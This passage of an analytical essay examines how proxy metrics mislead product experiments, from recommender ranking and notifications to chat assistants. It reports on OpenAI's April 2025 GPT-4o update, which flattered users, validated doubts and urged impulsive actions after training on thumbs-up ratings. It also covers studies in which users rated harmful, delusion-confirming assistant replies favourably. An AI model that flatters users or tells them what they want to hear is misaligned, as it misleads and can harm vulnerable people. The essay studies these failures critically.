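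Selecting changes by the proxy is still better than choosing at random, which would produce no gain on average. But selecting directly on welfare would produce a gain of 2.67, and about one in five of the changes selected by the proxy makes users worse off. The correlation between the proxy and welfare is 0.32 across all the changes, but only about 0.10 among the top 1%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of failure to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes". In the example, that means dividing every score by ten. This makes the forecast realistic but leaves the changes in the same order, so the team launches the same ones, including the harmful fifth.

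The team also needs to know how large the error is, and an experiment reveals only part of it. When the team repeats the test on new users, changes that won by luck will score lower, but changes that won by making headlines more misleading will score just as high.

YouTube gives an example from 2011 in which someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. A system that favours the most-clicked videos will promote misleading videos as well as good ones. When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. In the long run, more people kept coming back, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on an earlier industry workshop.

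Selection can do more damage when extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the normal case benign because welfare keeps rising as the company raises its threshold, even though the correlation between the metric and welfare shrinks towards zero. They also construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where welfare is low, and raising the threshold eventually drives expected welfare down to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

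Online experiments can produce extreme errors. A bug that ruined Bing's search results raised revenue far more than a successful change usually does. If Bing had ranked its experiments by short-run revenue, the bug would have been near the top.

### Extreme posts, timed notifications and copied content

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a metric into a range where its previous relationship to welfare no longer holds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that asked people whether posts were good or bad for the world. Among the 1% to 2% of posts that reached the most people, "good" ratings were less common than average and "bad" ratings more common. Unlike the top scorers in the worked example, which were still better than average, these posts were worse, so dividing their scores by ten would not have helped. However, the survey asked about the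 world rather than the viewer's own welfare, and a post that spreads widely may reach many people it was never meant for.

An aggressive treatment can help a team find an extremal failure because it moves the metric beyond its usual range. But the team will notice the failure only if it has a second measure, such as Facebook's survey ratings, to compare with the metric.

In causal failure, the company's own action breaks the connection between the metric and the goal. In the workshop example, a team sends a notification every seven days to raise activity at day 7. Suppose 30% of new users are normally active on day 7, and 40% of them are still active on day 60, compared with 10% of the rest, so 19% of all new users are active on day 60. The notification brings in another 20% of new users on day 7, but they glance at the app and leave.

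The team would expect 25% of users to be active on day 60 based on the old figures, because half would have a 40% chance and half a 10% chance. But if the notification changes nothing else, the extra users active on day 7 still have a 10% chance, and the total stays at 19%. Among those active on day 7, the share still active on day 60 drops from 40% to 28%. If the notification annoys some people into deleting the app, the total will fall below 19%. A more insistent notification would raise day-7 activity further and make the forecast less accurate.

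Adversarial failure occurs when other people have their own reasons to raise the metric. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Facebook's ranking rewarded engagement, so they mainly reposted copied content that had already attracted a lot of it.

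An ordinary experiment is poorly suited to detecting how page owners adapt to a new ranking. If Facebook changes the ranking for 1% of users, page owners have little reason to change what they post, because the other 99% still see the old ranking. A stronger treatment given to the same 1% would not help much. Page owners adapt after the launch, when everyone has the new ranking and no control group is left. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that long experiments with chronological feeds measured the effects on viewers but not on the people who produce the posts.

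### Reversals at Facebook and YouTube

Facebook called the group that saw a feed with fewer quality terms its minimal integrity holdout. Since the company had reason to think those terms improved the feed, the holdout was also a degradation experiment. According to an internal document from 2019, the biggest effects came from switching off the terms for clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After two years, the group's early gain in activity, including the 0.4% rise in posts seen, had become a loss.

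The later result comes from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the loss. It is also unclear when the effect changed sign or whether the treatment stayed the same. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep updating one side of a long experiment. If Facebook added better quality terms during those two years and withheld them from this group, the gap between the two feeds would have grown. The case is good evidence that a one-month test can favour a worse feed, but weaker evidence that people slowly tired of the feed they had in the first month.

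Meta still exempts a small share of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement, so that it can measure what its enforcement achieves.

YouTube began demoting sensational tabloid content in 2015. Cunningham and colleagues describe the result using remarks that Goodrow, who helped build YouTube's recommendation system, made in a 2017 book. In their account, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. YouTube's own account, also by Goodrow, mentions only that watch time increased 0.5% over two and a half months. Both accounts could be true, although it is odd that they give the same number with opposite signs, and neither includes a confidence interval. If the first account is right, a team that judged the change after three weeks would have cancelled it.

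YouTube has also changed its metrics several times. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was adding a "quality watch time" measure, partly to answer criticism that the service was addictive, but had not settled how it would work. YouTube used such metrics to decide staff pay, which gives people a strong incentive to raise them. It now describes a measure called valued watch time, which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars in surveys. Few people answer the surveys, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would give.

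Predicted ratings are a proxy too. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the 1% of videos with the best predicted ratings would be only about 0.53 standard deviations better than average in real ratings (0.2 × 2.67), compared with 2.67 if everyone answered and the videos were picked by their real ratings. Real ratings can also mislead. YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

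### Fewer notifications

Notifications are an easy way to raise activity for a while. In an experiment lasting more than a year, Facebook sent only the relevant ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A short test would have favoured sending more notifications. Time spent probably rose because people pay more attention to notifications when most are worth opening, although time spent is not enough to confirm this.

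Instagram's engineers reached a similar result by changing what their model predicted. A model that predicts clicks will send many notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead estimates how much difference each notification makes. It sent substantially fewer notifications than the click model, and Meta saw no decline in engagement. Without a confidence interval, we can't tell how large a decline Meta could have missed.

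Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that penalises repetitive notifications. The system significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the click-through rate. The higher rate is weak evidence of improvement, because it rises whenever a company drops the notifications people were least likely to click, even if nobody clicks more. Total clicks and return visits would be stronger evidence.

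### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

A metric can also mislead because the software learns from an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app ran a campaign against late-night viewing, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the recommender gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m., until one of them had appeared in the user's feed.

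Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

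The published standard errors treat each person's eight days as independent, which overstates the precision of the results, but the effects are large enough to remain statistically significant under even the most severe correction. Luo and colleagues also estimate that, among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, late-night use rose by 93%. That figure is their increase divided by the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night. People who received a boosted video were by definition using the app at night, so their own percentage increase must have been smaller.

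Luo and colleagues think the reminders retrained the recommender. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little chance to learn about their interest. When these people watched a reminder, their response became new training data, and the recommender began to show them related videos. In the eight weeks after the boost ended, the share of gaming videos in feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that had been most common in celebrity fans' feeds generally gained the most.

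This explanation is plausible, but the evidence leaves some doubt. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games. People may also watch different things late at night, so the extra late-night use could have changed the mix of videos. The comparison would also miss part of the effect if the recommender learned something general from the treatment group and applied it to everyone, because the control group would then have changed too.

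The campaign increased the late-night viewing it was meant to reduce, but a company that judges changes by total use would count it as a success. Luo and colleagues suggest that people got videos that suited them better, but they didn't measure sleep or mood, so they can't show whether people were better off.

The experiment is also evidence that mild treatments can cause harm. The boost put at most one extra reminder in each person's feed, on an app that shows a typical user about 400 videos a day. The team could see the effect because the app logged late-night use, a close proxy for the harm they were worried about.

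### How common reversals are

Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought such cases were unusual, and agreed that published work overstates how common they are because they make better stories. They expected exceptions in changes to content quality or relevance, in games that charge players more but drive them away, and in some pricing experiments. The Netflix comparison of 200 tests supports the view that such cases are unusual.

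In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues could not find a single Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other because of novelty or because users needed time to adjust. Significant effects more often grew in the direction they had started. Many apparent reversals are noise. Even if a change does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after three weeks. An early loss that shrinks towards zero by chance can therefore look like users warming to a feature.

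This is good evidence that reversals of logged metrics are uncommon in ordinary tests, but some are probably missing from the archives. Kohavi and colleagues advise teams to stop a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks, so a team might stop testing a change like YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos before its metrics could recover. Companies release a change that starts well to all users, and unless they keep a holdout, they can't see it turn bad. Sigerson and colleagues accept that systematic public evidence is scarce.

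Microsoft's criterion is also demanding because it requires both the early gain and the later loss to be significant. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting each, and the two chances are independent, only about 9% of true reversals will meet it. Even if only 1% of a platform's 10,000 annual experiments reversed, that would be 100 a year, probably concentrated among changes to content quality, where users' welfare is most at stake.

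The larger problem is that these comparisons measure only activity. A change that makes people use an app compulsively could raise activity in the first week and for years afterwards, so the comparisons would show no reversal.

Companies have tried to check activity metrics against what users tell them, with limited success. According to Facebook's documents, answers to general questions about satisfaction are often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a new ranking, meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, just under a third of the effect of leaving Facebook before the 2020 election. This is fairly good evidence that the new ranking had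 little effect on average well-being, but few companies could repeat such a survey for every launch.

Questions about a specific harm work better than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while measures of general well-being did not change. If a team suspects that a feature exposes teenagers to unwanted messages, for example, it should ask them about those messages.

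### Warning signs

A reviewer can check for each kind of failure, though every warning sign has an innocent explanation as well.

| Warning sign | Failure it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A holdout shows much less improvement than the launch tests promised | Regressional | The changes overlap or wear off |
| The items with the highest scores get the worst ratings | Extremal | They reached people they were not meant for |
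| The change acts directly on the metric, like a notification timed for day 7 | Causal | The notification is useful |
| Other people start producing whatever scores well | Adversarial | Users like it |

The most general warning sign is a fast metric that rises while return visits or survey scores do not. Since these slower measures are noisy, the reviewer should compare them with the gain the fast metric predicts, and not only with zero. Suppose that in past experiments each 1% rise in clicks went with a 0.2% rise in return visits. A new change raises clicks by 3%, so return visits should rise by about 0.6%. If the measured effect is −0.1%, with an interval from −0.4% to +0.2%, the fall is not statistically significant, but the interval excludes 0.6%, so the extra clicks are not bringing the usual benefit. If the interval runs from −1.0% to +0.8%, the test is too small to distinguish the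 usual benefit from none.

Comparing clicks against a holdout, a group of users who don't receive the changes, can reveal inflated results but may miss harm to users. If twenty launches each showed a 0.5% gain in clicks when first tested, and the holdout comparison shows a total gain of 2% rather than about 10%, luck probably inflated the original results. But if the changes raised clicks by making headlines misleading, the comparison may show the full 10%. The reviewer therefore also has to compare return visits and survey answers in the two groups.

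It is also worth checking every year or so whether the proxy still follows the slower measures across experiments. The check should cover every change the company tested, because the correlation among launched changes alone will look weak even if nothing has gone wrong. In the worked example, selection alone reduced it from 0.32 to 0.10.

Finally, an unusually large gain should prompt someone to look at what users are seeing. OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025 even though its test results were good. At Bing, revenue jumped both when engineers lengthened the ad headlines and when a bug ruined the search results. Revenue alone was not enough to distinguish the two cases, but anyone could have done so by trying a few searches.

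## Judging experiments on chat assistants

A chat assistant writes the answer itself instead of sending people to pages that someone else wrote, as a search engine does. People also ask it questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a partner, which makes it harder for an outside judge to tell whether they got what they needed. Companies still compare versions of an assistant mainly by logged behaviour, including thumbs-up ratings, return visits, conversation length and daily use.

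### Ratings, returns and long conversations

If the man with the headache asks an assistant about his symptom, he might give the reply a thumbs-up because it was correct, kind or confirmed what he already believed. He usually can't check which of these reasons applies. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, whereas a click at least shows that someone preferred one result to the others on the page. As with surveys, the people who rate replies may differ from those who don't.

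A user might return to a chat assistant within a few hours because the first answer helped or because it failed, as with a search engine, but also because they enjoyed being flattered. A long conversation, like a long search session, can be a sign of frustration or of progress, and the assistant can lengthen it, for example by ending every reply with a question. Daily use reflects all these reasons, as well as habit.

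### Meta's forecast of return visits

Some companies try to predict engagement before any user sees a new version. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, the Meta study that measures whether users return within six hours, describes a method for choosing which versions to A/B test. Each test takes seven days, and teams have more candidates than they can test.

The researchers first trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours. They then gave each new version the same 4,832 saved conversations, cut off at a user's message, and had the classifier score its replies. A formula combined the difference in average scores with three other features to predict the change in engagement over seven days. One of those features was whether the new model's capability tier was higher than, lower than or equal to the control's.

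The study covers 489 comparisons between a new version and its control, from 27 experiments. The main test uses 113 comparisons from eight experiments that Meta ran after fixing the formula. Engagement changed significantly in 68 of them. The method predicted a significant change 75 times and was right 58 times, which gives an F1 score (a balance between false alarms and missed changes) of

F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

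It never predicted a rise in engagement when engagement fell significantly, or a fall when it rose significantly. The classifier's score alone reached only 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

Most of the improvement came from the capability tier. In the 35 comparisons between models from different tiers, the full method scored 97.1% and the classifier alone 3.0%. In the other 78, the full method scored 66.7% and the classifier 63.0%, a gap that could easily be chance. Yet Meta uses the method to choose between stages of a model's training and between sets of instructions, and these choices mostly involve models from the same tier.

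The classifier's failure is a reason to be careful about using return visits as a training label. It had learned which replies tended to precede a return in past conversations, but when the models differed in capability, it gave higher scores to the version that people then used less. As with the surrogate paradox, a pattern across past users did not predict the effect of a change. The study doesn't establish why.

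Even a perfect score would show only that Meta could forecast engagement. The paper warns that tuning an assistant towards this target could reward needlessly long interactions. It recommends using the forecast only to decide what to test, and basing launch decisions on experiments and human review.

Replacing users with a language model requires further assumptions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) shows that such tests need conditions much like those behind a surrogate index. In the paper's application to headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, the model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people.

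### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

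The update then went through the company's usual checks. These included offline tests, which score a model's replies to prepared prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small A/B test, which tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers who had chatted with it reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the metrics over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

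The A/B test was a poor check on this change because users' approval had already shaped the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them in a test, whether or not its advice is better. Those metrics would have been unlikely to expose the problem in a more flattering version, at least until the flattery became unpleasant. Anyone who read the replies could already see the harm. Within days, users were complaining that ChatGPT called them geniuses, and it told one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

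By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, add an optional trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with personality or reliability, even when A/B results look good.

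Later reporting gave return visits a larger role. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going.

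OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version only with the current one, so adding slightly more flattery to an assistant that already flatters people can look harmless, and such changes can add up.

### What companies say they are aiming for

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users reach their goals and pays attention to whether they come back because that shows ChatGPT is useful. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. A company can pursue both healthy engagement and growth, but a target for daily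 use gives teams a reason to prefer the explanation that users return because they are satisfied.

Some users preferred the older model. Fortune (2026) reported protests when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, although only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. These users may have stayed because GPT-4o served them unusually well or because they had become attached to it in ways they would later regret, and daily use alone can't distinguish between the two.

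### When users approve of harmful conversations

A company can check ratings against a judgement that doesn't come from the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this with conversations on Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Another Claude model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to lead people to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. A conversation might be graded "severe" if the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

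In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often by sending a message it wrote and then regretting it. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings only when they notice the harm.

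The study doesn't show that the harmful replies caused the higher ratings, because nobody saw a different reply to the same message. The grader came within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but being off by one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Still, the pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

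Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer and helps to train an assistant. On 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, choosing the replies the model scored highest barely changed the rate of harmfully deferential replies. That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but a company couldn't rely on this model to eliminate those replies.

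### A trial with five doses of companionship

The best evidence on dose comes from a trial outside the companies' own products, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,028 British adults were assigned to five versions of Llama, an openly available model, and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

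The researchers controlled how much the model behaved like a companion with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to increase this behaviour or subtracted to make the model colder. The strength ran from −1 to +1. At +1, the model expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and expressed interest in the relationship. A separate study of 297 people confirmed that equal changes in strength produced roughly equal changes in companion-like behaviour.

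The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones, leaving out the unaltered model.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, from 0 to 100 | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it was, from 0 to 100 | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended, from 0 to 100 | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, from 0 to 100 | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to +0.05) |
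| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to +0.10) |

A short test would have exaggerated the appeal of the warmer versions. They scored 11 points higher for engagement in the first session, but the gap had shrunk to four points by the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations also increased over time, and did so faster with the warmer versions. Much of that increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

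Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these participants liked the model less over time but found it harder to leave. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more fitted this pattern. Fitting the pattern isn't a diagnosis, and some people will fit it by chance because the weekly answers are noisy. When participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, those with warmer versions were not significantly more likely to do so.

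The trial did not show that the warmer versions were harmless. The interval for emotional health implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. That is slightly more than the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election, so the trial could have missed a harm as large as that benefit.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a treatment strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the model seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.3. A company that tested only the strongest version could therefore underestimate how much attachment a small increase in warmth would cause.

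### Time spent and other comparisons

The trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology varied style instead of strength. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

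People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, even after adjusting for their levels at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, with averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, so people who became lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more as a result.

The differences between the randomised groups were small. Compared with text, the voice modes reduced loneliness by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and also reduced dependence. These estimates need caution because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT, which the voice modes had increased. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was responsible.

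The choice of comparison matters in other studies too. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after their sessions than before them. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial of 296 new university students. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who texted a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. A chatbot can briefly improve someone's mood without making them less lonely over two weeks.

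*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar split in five studies with 3,075 participants. Over three weeks, discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic assistant made people feel good in the moment but didn't increase their intellectual humility or their connection to people they knew. Other product designs may do better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a six-week study in which students given an app built to support well-being fared better than students without it.

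### Rare and severe harms

A strong dose can reveal harms that affect many people a little, such as attachment or reliance. Psychological crises are much rarer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm, but it can be used as a base rate in a calculation.

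Suppose an update raises that rate by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%, which would mean 56,000 more people. If each of them scores one standard deviation lower on a mood survey, the average score falls by 0.00007 standard deviations. Detecting that drop would take about 3.3 billion people per group, by the usual sample-size formula. Return visits could be even less useful as a metric, since someone with a delusion may return many times a day.

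A test that counts cases directly needs far fewer users. With a base rate of 0.07%, detecting a 10% relative increase takes about 2.3 million users per group, which is feasible for a service with 800 million weekly users. The test depends on a classifier that can recognise the signs. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, false alarms would outnumber real cases and the test would need more than twice as many users.

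For the gravest outcomes, the obstacle is ethical as well as statistical. If a change raises the risk of a rare event by a proportion r, a test with an 80% chance of detecting it will cause roughly this many extra events in the treatment group:

extra events = 16 × (1 + r/2) / r

The base rate cancels out, so the result is the same whether the event normally happens to one user in a thousand or one in a million. A test that can detect a doubling of the risk (r = 1) causes about 24 extra events. A stronger treatment increases r and reduces the number of extra events, but never below about eight. No company could justify such a test if the event were suicide.

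Companies can instead look for earlier signs, such as replies that confirm a delusion. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A company can count such replies in an ordinary A/B test, or use prepared prompts to elicit them before any user is at risk. It can also read what users write to it. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were one of the company's first warnings, and it was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.
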